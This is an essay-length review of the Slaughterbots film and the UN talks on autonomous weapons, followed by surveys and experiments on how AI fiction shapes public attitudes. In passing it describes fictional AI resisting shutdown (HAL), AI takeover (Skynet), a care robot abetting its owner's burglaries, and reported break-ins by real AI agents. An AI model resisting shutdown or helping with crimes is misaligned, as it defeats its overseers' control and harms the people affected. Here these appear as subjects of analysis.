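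*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a company named StratoEnergetics presents a palm-sized drone on stage, as if launching a new phone. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a few grams of explosive. It flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in the mannequin's head. News reports then show swarms killing politicians in the US Capitol and student activists at universities, and nobody knows who sent them. At the end Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that AI could do enormous good, even in defence, but that letting machines choose whom to kill would be disastrous and that there is still time to prevent it.

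His appearance merges the story with the expert's opinion. Viewers of *2001* or *Ex Machina* had to read the publicity to learn that scientists had helped. Here a professor vouches on screen for the whole film, including parts he didn't write that fall outside computer science.

The institute released the film on 12 November 2017, the day before governments in Geneva began their first formal talks on autonomous weapons. Russell presented it there at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Big Think's *Attack of the Slaughterbots*. Crowder counted hundreds of thousands of YouTube views by early December, and other reports soon gave more than two million. *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, gives a total of more than 70 million. The institute did not explain how it counted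 these views, which may include broadcasts and clips on other platforms, and a view can last only a few seconds.

The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, shortly before another UN conference. In it, anyone who wants to kill a particular group can get the weapons. The makers had a more precise demand this time. Jones (2021) explained in *Special Newsletter* that the film promoted the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The newsletter also included a request to sign an Amnesty International petition.

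### Whether it could happen

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the original film. A summary of his article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017), where he worked, calls the film "very much science fiction" and says that its slick production hides leaps of logic. In his main argument, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Scharre agreed that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions about people: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would find a defence, that governments could not keep such weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise huge coordinated attacks.

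Russell and three co-authors from the Future of Life Institute replied in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (Russell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2018). They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, was already in mass production, though it still needed a radio link to an operator. In 2016 the US military had released 103 unarmed miniature drones from three fighter jets, which flew as a coordinated swarm. Russell and his co-authors expected an arms race to make such drones smaller, cheaper and far more numerous.

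The sharpest disagreement was over defences. Scharre wrote that armed forces were already learning to jam, shoot down and trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell's group replied that in the Blitz, after 40,000 bomber sorties against British cities, countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective, although no country had ever had a stronger motive to improve them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it seems to concern attempts to stop the bombers, while chicken wire is closer to an air-raid shelter, which protects people without bringing down any aircraft. A commenter on the online essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* suggested that in an attack people would simply stay indoors or carry helmets and umbrellas. That might save many lives, but an attack that left a city's people afraid to go outside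 would still be serious.

Russell did not quite stand by the executive's boast that nothing could stop the drones. When Crowder asked whether it was salesmanship, Russell said, "Well, of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?" but added that he knew of no effective countermeasure. Nobody in the film contradicts the executive, so a viewer has no way to tell that the line might be a sales pitch.

Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, argued in The Conversation that developing such weapons for mass use would be beyond the means of terrorists and most armies, and that killers had cheaper methods. In Rwanda in 1994, they murdered 850,000 people in three months, mostly with machetes and garden tools. Russell's group thought that mass-produced drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could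 have bought millions of the drones on the black market. But this reply assumes that governments would first mass-produce the drones and then lose control of them, which Scharre had disputed. An article in Lawfare supports Lee's critics better, because it describes how people could build somewhat larger drones in a garage with a 3D printer and parts from Amazon.

Lee also thought that the film might cause panic when the public needed calm discussion. Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, writing alongside him, defended it as a wake-up call more than a realistic forecast. He noted that the landmine treaty had roughly halved casualties, even though some countries never joined it. Wright's defence is reasonable for a campaign film, but it doesn't match Russell's closing speech, in which he tells viewers that they have seen a future that will happen unless governments act.

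By February 2018 the two sides had narrowed their differences. In a passage that CNAS (2018) quotes, Scharre wrote that people who agreed about the technology could still disagree about how human institutions would respond to it. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would launch larger and more autonomous attacks, citing a recent attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He still doubted that such groups could carry out attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

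Russell's expertise in AI therefore made the film more accurate on a point that its best-informed critic never contested. The disputed parts were about arms production, air defence and terrorism, subjects on which Russell had no special authority.

Later events have not settled the argument. The institute claimed in 2021 that slaughterbots had already appeared on the battlefield, but by then it was using the word for any AI weapon that selects and kills people without human intervention, a much broader category than swarms of palm-sized killer drones. In an essay on small drones, Choussat (2026) thought the remaining obstacle was fitting the parts together, at least for an attacker willing to kill indiscriminately. According to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently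 in a few conflicts, but no army has yet used them widely.

### The UN talks before and after the film

| Date | Campaign | UN talks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launches | |
| May 2014 | Campaigners lobby in Geneva | Informal meeting of experts |
| December 2016 | | Governments agree to hold formal talks |
| November 2017 | *Slaughterbots* released and screened in Geneva | First formal talks, which end with a promise of more |
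| December 2021 | Sequel released just beforehand | Conference ends without starting treaty negotiations |
| November 2026 | Campaigners call for binding rules | Governments agree to draft rules by 2028 |

Eleven months before *Slaughterbots* appeared, governments had decided to hold the formal talks. At the first session, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, supported a ban, while France and Germany wanted a political declaration in favour of human control. Delegations usually settle such positions before they travel, so a film released the day before the session is unlikely to have affected them. Russell considered it a small victory that everyone agreed to continue the talks. He put the chance of a ban within a decade at less than half.

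The sequel's success is easier to judge, because the institute released it to press a particular demand at a particular conference. The conference did not take up the demand, and five years later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was still pressing governments to begin negotiations.

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva again. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted the rules to be binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The members settled on two years of work towards an agreement that may or may not be binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair, Julien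 Thöni, said they had agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute and one of Russell's co-authors, complained that governments thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

The convention works by consensus, so one country can block any decision. A film could lead to a treaty there only by persuading the governments most opposed to one, and nothing suggests that *Slaughterbots* persuaded the Russian or American government. It might have helped to widen support among other countries. But in the same years Guterres, the Red Cross and the Pope all called for binding rules, and armies used more and more drones in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Diplomats who had followed the war in Ukraine had reason to worry about drones without seeing the film.

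It is even harder to separate the film's effect from the campaign's, because the same people ran both. The Future of Life Institute paid for the film and also organised an open letter against the weapons, which thousands of researchers signed. Russell presented the film at the campaign's own event. In the same period, hundreds of scientists in Canada and Australia wrote to their prime ministers in support of a ban. The introduction to Lee and Wright's debate credited *Slaughterbots* to the campaign and didn't mention the institute. If a delegate changed position that winter, any of these efforts could have been the cause.

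A researcher could have gathered better evidence by interviewing delegates before and after the screening, or by comparing those who attended with similar delegates who did not. Carpenter had the access to do something like this, but published the study twenty months before the film came out. The evidence for the influence of *WarGames* at least includes a president's question and a general's answer, but there is no known equivalent for *Slaughterbots*.

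The film's title came into use as a word for autonomous weapons. By 2022 supporters of a ban were warning of "slaughterbots", Fortune (2022) reported, and Choussat used the word as an ordinary noun four years later. But the film did not quickly replace *The Terminator* as the usual reference. Seven months after its release, ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (June 2018), an essay from an Estonian security institute, described conversations about military robots in which somebody always mentioned science fiction, usually *The Terminator*. The essay also quotes Scharre, who wondered in his book whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

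### Obedient machines

The drones in *Slaughterbots* kill exactly the people they were sent to kill, so they are not misaligned. Russell made the film partly to stop officials from thinking of Skynet, and he was right that people could commit a massacre with drones without a rebellious computer. But a treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed completely without making an AI company's systems any more likely to do what the company intended. Progress on preventing misalignment could even make the killers' drones more reliable.

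The campaign's older argument was closer to misalignment, because it concerned machines that would, without malice, do things their makers and users never intended. Sharkey worried about a robot that shoots a civilian whom its commander wanted to spare. Fortune gives the example of a weapon that correctly identifies an enemy tank but doesn't account for the kindergarten beside it.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* find the right faces every time, so the film leaves out the risk of hitting the wrong people. Russell told Crowder that a real drone would need to work only half the time. That is true for a terrorist, who doesn't care about mistakes, but an army trying to obey the law has to care. Someone who knows the subject only from the film would conclude that AI weapons are dangerous because they work so well, but Sharkey had spent years warning that they would be too unreliable.

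## Surveys of science fiction viewers and their views of AI

Carpenter found that having seen *The Terminator* made no significant difference to Americans' views of autonomous weapons. Other researchers have asked about science fiction as a whole and AI in general. Most surveys have found that keen science fiction viewers like AI about as much as other people do, or slightly more, whereas they should be the most hostile to it if frightening films simply frightened people.

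### What AI brings to mind

In March 2020 Brewer and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Two coders independently sorted the open-ended answers, some into more than one category. Almost half of respondents wrote something general, such as "robots" or "computers", while 13 percent used the Pandora's box frame, 9 percent used the social progress frame, and 11 percent named science fiction.

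The *Terminator* films or Skynet came up 35 times, *I, Robot* (2004), in which household robots turn on people, came up 15 times, and HAL or *2001* came up 10 times. The *Terminator* series had no known scientific adviser, yet people mentioned it more than three times as often as *2001*, which had some of the most distinguished advisers. This difference is probably due more to reach than to advice, since *The Terminator* had five sequels, the latest of which had opened only a few months earlier. Neither *Ex Machina* nor *WarGames* is on the researchers' list of the most mentioned works, which ends with *Star Trek* at five mentions.

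Fewer than one respondent in 50 thought first of the Terminator, and about one in 200 thought first of HAL. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa got 45 mentions, more than either. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, found much the same when they asked 1,222 Americans that spring to describe AI in one word. "Robot" and similar words made up 37 percent of the answers. Another 11 percent referred to future technology, often by naming a fictional machine such as HAL or R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and people would probably be more likely to name a chatbot now.

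Respondents who named a film also did not necessarily fear AI. Only about 1 percent of the 1,936 respondents both named science fiction and used the Pandora's box frame. Someone who typed only "Terminator" probably meant it negatively, but the coders had no way of knowing. People who named a work of fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else, whereas those who used the Pandora's box frame supported it less and those who used the social progress frame supported it more.

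Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name it. Each step up a four-step viewing scale raised the odds by about a third. (The paper gives an odds ratio of 10.02, but its coefficient of .28 implies 1.32, so 10.02 looks like a misprint.) Yet frequent viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as a Pandora's box or as a source of progress. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI in each of these ways and less likely to name a film. Science fiction seems to have given its viewers examples of AI but not a shared opinion about it.

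### Whether viewing changed support for AI

Brewer's team surveyed 1,205 of the same people again in September and October 2020. In both rounds they asked how much respondents supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it altogether. They reversed the scoring of the last answer and averaged the three into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). This group's average rose slightly, from 2.57 to 2.66.

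To test whether watching science fiction went with a change in support, the researchers predicted each person's autumn score from their spring score, age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, overall television viewing and several other characteristics. Science fiction viewing in the spring did not help to predict the autumn score once these were taken into account. Each step up the viewing scale went with a change of .02, which is too small to tell apart from zero. Each step up a similar scale for following technology news went with a rise of .10.

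The researchers then checked whether viewing mattered in combination with other habits. Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on the level of another, and they test for it by multiplying the two scores together. For viewing and technology news the coefficient was .06, and for viewing and talking about technology with family, friends or co-workers it was −.09. Together with the coefficient for viewing alone, these give the predicted difference in support for each step up the viewing scale:

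difference = .02 + .06 × news − .09 × talk

Following technology news and talking about technology are each scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone who scores 0 on both, each step up in science fiction viewing goes with a difference of .02, which is close to zero. For someone who follows technology news nearly every day but rarely talks about technology, the difference is .20 per step, or .60 across the whole viewing scale. The researchers' own predictions are similar. Among people who did not follow technology news, the predicted scores were 2.40 for the heaviest viewers of science fiction and 2.33 for non-viewers. Among people who followed it nearly every day, they were 2.89 and 2.30.

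Talking about technology was associated with a shift in the opposite direction. Among people who did not watch science fiction, those who talked about technology nearly every day scored 2.48 on a five-point scale, and those who hardly ever did scored 2.59. Among the heaviest viewers, the same two groups scored 1.77 and 2.65, a gap of 0.88 points.

The formula also helps explain why viewing seemed to make no difference overall. For the average respondent, who scored 1.60 for news and 1.15 for talk, the two influences almost exactly cancel, leaving a difference of about .01 per step. For someone who does both nearly every day, the difference is −.07 per step. The overall finding is therefore better described as two opposite tendencies than as no tendency.

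Brewer's team suggested a reason for each tendency. Between the two rounds, American news coverage of AI was mostly favourable. In a sample of 114 stories, 55 percent used the social progress frame and 33 percent the Pandora's box frame. A viewer who reads that AI is helping doctors may decide that *The Terminator* is far-fetched and that the helpful machines of *Star Trek* are more realistic. Talking about AI with other people may have the opposite effect, because dangerous machines are more fun to talk about than useful ones.

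Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them. The survey did not ask which films people had watched, and its question about conversations on "new kinds of technology" might have captured talk about phones. The researchers had predicted the interaction with news but had left open the direction of the interaction with talk, so the talk finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The interactions also added very little, since including them and a third that did not involve fiction raised the explained share of the variation in autumn scores only from 48.5 to 49.3 percent. The researchers warned against making too much of it.

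### Robots, image generators and farms

*Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) reports an earlier survey, one of the few to ask about particular films. The researchers questioned 132 people at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where the audience came in costume, and 155 people online. They asked which of twelve robot films people had seen and measured attitudes with a standard scale of negative feelings about robots. People who had seen more of the films had fewer negative feelings, with a correlation of −.281, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in attitude.

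The researchers also looked at each film separately. Seeing *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E*, which all have likeable robots, was associated with slightly warmer attitudes. Seeing *2001* or *The Terminator* was not significantly associated with attitudes. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to comparing a film that had expert advisers (*2001*) with one that had none (*The Terminator*), and there was no clear difference between them. But with 287 respondents, many of whom had presumably seen several of the same films, only a large difference would have been detectable. The scale also measured how people felt about dealing with robots, which has little to do with what HAL or Skynet did.

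Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 American adults in December 2022 about programs that generate images. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to believe that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. For each step up the viewing scale, support was .13 higher and belief in these harms was .07 higher. Frequent viewers held stronger opinions on both subjects, which fits Shrum's suggestion that television strengthens attitudes people already have. A real tweet in which an artist expressed concern about the programs also lowered support for AI art more among frequent viewers than among others.

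A more recent survey had different results. Bingaman and Tellesen (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, surveyed 601 Californians in February and March 2025. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to think that AI would harm agriculture, by .11 for each step on a four-point scale. They were no more likely to think that it would harm society as a whole, and no more opposed to using it to manage crops, animals, water or supplies.

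The researchers wondered whether viewers were thinking of the hungry, ruined worlds of post-apocalyptic films, but it would be odd for such films to make people fear for farms and not for society. Viewing made a significant difference to only one of the eleven attitudes they measured, which could easily happen by chance with that many tests. The survey had no question about AI taking over, so it cannot show whether viewers' fear of that has grown since 2020.

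### Takeover and realism

Nader's team gave people a list of things that AI might be able to do and asked them to tick any they believed. Of 1,222 respondents, 228 ticked "take over the world", 624 ticked replacing human jobs, and 532 ticked running surveillance on people. Those who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to tick takeover. They were somewhat more likely to tick jobs and surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

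Whether people found the films realistic mattered a little more than whether they relied on them. Among respondents who thought entertainment shows AI realistically, 24 percent believed that AI could take over, compared with 19 percent of those who thought it does not. The researchers report the difference as significant. The counts they print are too small to rule out chance, though their test may also have included people who were undecided about realism. Respondents who found entertainment realistic were much more optimistic about AI's future, which makes it hard to argue that taking films seriously makes people dread the technology. Expectations about AI could also shape how realistic films seem, because someone who already expects machines to take over will naturally find *The Terminator* realistic.

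Respondents also rated individual works, and 44 percent called the AI in *2001* realistic, compared with 35 percent for the *Terminator* films. This fits Kirby's account that film-makers hire scientists partly to make their inventions look possible. But the figures were higher for *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system (54 percent), and the series *Black Mirror* (57 percent). Audiences may judge realism by resemblance to the devices they own, which would favor HAL, whose calm voice resembles Siri's and Alexa's, over Skynet's robot assassins.

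Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023) asked 2,201 American adults how realistic they found the AI in films including *Ex Machina* and *I, Robot*. For *Ex Machina*, which had expert advisers, 23 percent thought the AI very or somewhat realistic, 15 percent disagreed, and 62 percent had no opinion. For *I, Robot*, 42 percent thought the AI realistic and 38 percent had no opinion. Among people who had an opinion, about six in ten called *Ex Machina* realistic and about seven in ten said so of *I, Robot*. The films differed more in how many people had an opinion at all. Most people without one had probably not seen the film, so they could not have learned about AI from it. Even among keen film fans, half had no opinion of *Ex Machina*.

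In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) asked 121 people whether fiction had influenced them, and 113 reported at least some influence. One respondent, a student of aerospace engineering, thought fictional portrayals of AI were "rarely helpful in understanding it". The sample is unlikely to represent the general public, because the researchers advertised the survey on Reddit forums about science fiction and AI and then, when few people replied, among their own contacts. A third of the respondents had doctorates. People are also poor judges of what has shaped their opinions.

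| Survey | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riek and colleagues | 287 people, mostly British or American, 2010 | Which of 12 robot films they had seen; negative feelings about robots | More films seen, fewer negative feelings (correlation −.281) |
| Brewer and colleagues, on AI in general | 1,936 Americans in March 2020, 1,205 of them again that autumn | Frequency of watching science fiction; support for AI | No overall link with support or with change in it |
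| Nader and colleagues | 1,222 Americans, spring 2020 | Sources of information and perceived realism; belief that AI could take over | No link with using entertainment as a source; 24 percent against 19 percent by perceived realism |
| Brewer and colleagues, on image generators | 1,035 Americans, December 2022 | Frequency of watching science fiction; views of AI art | More support (.13 per step) and more worry (.07 per step) |
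| Santos and colleagues | 121 volunteers, early 2023 | People's own estimate of fiction's influence | 113 reported some influence |
| Morning Consult | 2,201 Americans, April 2023 | Perceived realism of particular films | *Ex Machina* realistic to 23 percent, *I, Robot* to 42 percent |
| Bingaman and Tellesen | 601 Californians, early 2025 | Frequency of watching science fiction; expected effects of AI | More harm expected to farming (.11 per step), no link for society |

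### Why viewers of frightening films often like the technology

The simplest explanation is self-selection, meaning that people choose what they watch. Someone who enjoys gadgets is more likely to see a film about robots and more likely to approve of real ones, even if the film has no influence. This problem affects every survey in the table. Riek's team noted that fans of science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

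UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views*, an article on the University of Delaware's news site, reports that 67 percent of frequent science fiction viewers in the 2020 survey wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 percent of people who did not watch the genre. Brewer found this "particularly fascinating", given how often films show AI as a threat. But when the researchers later accounted for respondents' education, income, sex, news habits and other characteristics, science fiction viewing was no longer significantly linked to support for AI development. Most of the twelve-point gap therefore seems to come from other differences between viewers and non-viewers.

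However, this kind of adjustment can hide a real influence. Suppose a teenager sees *2001*, becomes fascinated by computers and reads technology news for the rest of her life. A researcher who compares her only with people who read as much technology news will attribute her enthusiasm to the news, even though the film started it.

The 2020 panel avoided part of this difficulty by measuring change, and it found no change associated with viewing alone. That favours self-selection, but the panel covered only six months. The average respondent was 49 and had been able to watch films about dangerous computers for decades. Cultivation is supposed to work slowly, so most of its effect on such a person would have happened long before the first interview and been counted in the starting score.

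Excitement may also play a part, as it did for virtual reality after *The Lawnmower Man*. A viewer may be appalled by what HAL does in *2001* but impressed that a computer might one day talk like that. Viewers of science fiction also tend to favour inventions that do not exist, such as uploading a human mind to a computer, which *Black Mirror* has shown both as a happy afterlife and as a form of torture. The film survey gives this explanation little support, since warmer feelings about robots were associated with having seen the gentle *Wall-E* but not with having seen *2001* or *The Terminator*.

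Riek's team favored familiarity as the explanation. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact with members of another group reduces prejudice against them, and the team suggested that seeing robots on screen might have a similar effect. Few people in 2010 had met a robot more advanced than a vacuum cleaner, so most people's only contact with such robots was through films. The 2020 survey found a similar pattern for real devices. Among people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 63 percent supported developing AI, compared with 51 percent of people who did not use one. This gap is as large as the one between viewers and non-viewers. Like that gap, it does not show that exposure increased support, because people who dislike AI are less likely to buy an Alexa.

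Selection, excitement and familiarity could all apply to the same person, and no survey so far can separate them. All three would explain why viewers like AI, but liking AI is a poor guide to whether someone thinks it is dangerous. The image generator survey shows that people can support a technology and still expect it to do harm, and many AI researchers hold that combination of views. If a film made viewers both more interested in AI and more wary of it, a single score for support might not change.

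### What the surveys could not measure

All the surveys of viewing habits relied on people's memory of what they watched. "A few times a month" is a guess for most people, and respondents may have disagreed about whether, for example, a superhero film with a villainous robot counts as science fiction. Such errors usually make a link look weaker than it is, so they could partly explain the lack of a clear result in the 2020 panel.

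A more serious problem is that a single question about science fiction groups *Ex Machina* with *The Terminator*, so it can't show whether expert advice made a difference. Only Riek's team recorded who had seen which films, and it measured feelings about robots, not beliefs about AI danger. A better survey could ask people which of a dozen AI stories they had seen, half of them made with known advisers, and ask the same people again a year or two later.

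It would also need better questions about danger. The support score covers research, funding and bans. Nader's tick-box for taking over the world comes closer, but people could tick it for different reasons. One person might believe that a computer will wake up and hate humanity, as Skynet does. Another might worry that an AI given a badly worded goal will resist being switched off, as HAL does in Clarke's novel. The second person understands misaligned AI better, but the survey would record the same answer for both.

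Sampling also limits what the smaller surveys can show. Students are younger and better educated than the public, and in Nader's survey younger and better educated people were more optimistic about AI. The people at the *Blade Runner* screening had bought tickets for a costumed evening at the cinema, which makes them an unrepresentative group for a study of films. The Californian survey used paid volunteers and did not weight their answers to match the state's population.

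The only panel is from 2020, when 59 percent of Americans had heard only a little about AI and 13 percent had heard nothing. Films can influence people's beliefs more when they know little about a subject. By 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and newspapers were reporting break-ins by real AI agents. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years may care much less about what HAL was like, or may see a resemblance between HAL and real AI that nobody could have seen in 2020.

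## Experiments: what changes when people see or recall AI fiction

The surveys could not separate the effects of films from differences in who watches them. Experiments can, because they assign people at random to see a film or not, which spreads keen fans roughly evenly between the two groups. There have been few such experiments on AI fiction, and most used something much smaller than a film, such as a question about films or a still picture.

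### Reminding people of killer robots

In a 2018 article for Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter described an experiment on whether a reminder of science fiction changes opinions about autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before the ones about weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected the answers.

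Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. This undercuts critics' claim that the campaign for a ban was frightening the public with its name. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

People who had seen a lot of the films, however, were more opposed to the weapons than other people were, and more strongly so if they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder does seem to have moved them, perhaps by bringing Skynet to mind or by prompting them to answer as they thought a fan should. Viewing history was not randomly assigned, so the heavy viewers' greater opposition could have other causes, just as the survey correlations could. Heavy viewers were also a small part of a sample that the researchers had already split in two, and findings about small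 subgroups often fail to replicate.

Science fiction viewers in the surveys liked AI at least as much as other people did, but the keenest viewers disliked its use in weapons. These findings are compatible, since someone can want more AI in hospitals and none in missiles.

### How to word a question about weapons

Carpenter had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons in an earlier survey. The result had some legal importance because Human Rights Watch had argued that the weapons would violate the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1899 Hague Convention that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where the laws of war have no specific rule.

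Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the survey but told some respondents that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others that they were not. He also varied whether the weapons would protect American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opinion could still change and that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

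Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to favour the weapons but none to oppose them. Asking people to imagine robots slaughtering civilians would presumably have moved opinion the other way. Carpenter also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, so it is useless to ask them to assume that a weapon is vital and works perfectly. Carpenter preferred to ask a plain question and then invite people to explain their answers. Of the people Horowitz gave no extra information, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them.

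Horowitz replied that he had left out the unfavourable versions because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and only favourable information could test how firm their opposition was. He added that plain questions also have faults, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy, and many people have no settled opinion to explain.

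Carpenter's question measures what people think now, while Horowitz's versions measure how far an argument could change their minds. Horowitz's measure matters more for judging the influence of films, because a film might also change people's minds. Carpenter also ran a test of this kind, comparing "killer robots" with drier wording, and found no difference.

Later researchers tested the unfavourable versions. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment on Americans' worries about accidents, who would be responsible when something went wrong, and the indignity of being killed by a machine. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy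 was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

People therefore seem to respond more to what a weapon might do than to a name that reminds them of a film. *Slaughterbots* leaves out the risk of hitting the wrong target.

### A sentence and a picture

The March 2020 survey in which Brewer's team asked Americans what AI brought to mind also included an experiment, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. All 1,936 respondents read a short definition of AI. One group also read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the social progress frame). Another read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity" (the Pandora's box frame). A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

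The researchers varied the pictures independently of the texts. One set showed an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, another showed two friendly-looking household robots, and a third showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. The remaining participants saw no picture. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions made sixteen groups of about 120 people each.

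The researchers then measured support for AI on the 0-to-4 scale they used in their later work. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.55 among those who read both, 2.50 among those who read neither and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Only the gap between the hopeful and the frightening sentence was statistically significant. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 percent of the time. This difference is close to the one Gerbner's group found between heavy and light television viewers.

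The pictures alone made no significant difference to support for AI, which was about the same among people who saw the film villains and people who saw the Amazon speaker. Pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who got the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who got the frightening sentence with Skynet and Ultron. These groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap of about half a point can't be attributed to the film images alone.

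Bingaman and colleagues thought people might not have known what to conclude from the pictures alone. A picture of the Terminator beside a dictionary-style definition could be a warning or a joke, and a sentence about the end of humanity makes clear that it is a warning. If they are right, film images mostly strengthen a message that comes from somewhere else, as when newspapers put a Terminator above an article about the United Nations. However, the experiment measured only whether people became warier, not whether they learned what to be wary of.

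### Watching a whole film

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, tested a much stronger treatment, a full-length film. The researchers randomly assigned 56 students, most of them women in their early twenties, to watch one of two films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man claiming to have invented a time machine. The two groups were about equally absorbed, scoring 5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale of transportation.

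Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that help elderly people, for example whether they could name chores the robots might do. The robot film raised this rating by one point on a five-point scale. When the students answered again online about 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. Hardly any other experiments on AI fiction have tested whether effects last.

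The film did not make students significantly more willing to use such a robot. The estimated difference was 0.16 points, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds. The researchers did find an indirect path, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that using one suited their principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the film's effect on the clarity of students' ideas rests on random assignment, while the other links are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. The researchers also suggested that a clearer idea might make some people less willing to use a robot, which would explain why the film had no significant overall effect.

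Appel's team asked whether students felt they understood service robots but did not check what they believed, which could have been wrong. The robot in *Robot and Frank* goes along with its owner's burglaries because planning them is good for his mind, so it is a mild case of misaligned AI. The questionnaire asked about elderly care, and nobody knows how many students noticed the misalignment. The researchers also warned that a film in which human arrogance leads to a dangerous machine might have had more negative effects.

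In some earlier experiments that Appel and colleagues reviewed, people who had just read short stories used information from them, both correct and incorrect, to answer a quiz about the real world. This is the best experimental reason to think that a scientific adviser could make a difference, since audiences cannot pick up an error that the adviser has removed. Readers relied on a story less when it took place in a fantastic world than when it took place in a familiar one. This suggests that audiences would pick up errors more easily from *Ex Machina*, which is set in something like the present, than from *Star Trek*.

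### Dystopian stories and political violence

Researchers have tested dystopian stories without AI more thoroughly than stories about AI. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) gave people passages and clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes teenagers fight to the death on television. They then asked how far various actions against an unjust government are justified, on a slider from 0 (never) to 100 (always). A control group answered the same questions without seeing anything first.

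| Action | *The Hunger Games* | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damage to property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

These averages cover 550 people from all three experiments. The story made radical action seem more justified but did not change how justified civil disobedience seemed. In the third experiment, *The Hunger Games* had more effect than text and video about real protests in Thailand. People who got *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest at 30, compared with 23 for those who got the material on Thailand.

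Jones and Paris found no sign that *The Hunger Games*, a story about a murderous government, made people trust politicians less. Trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after it and 37 without it, which is not a significant difference. Support for open political debate rose slightly.

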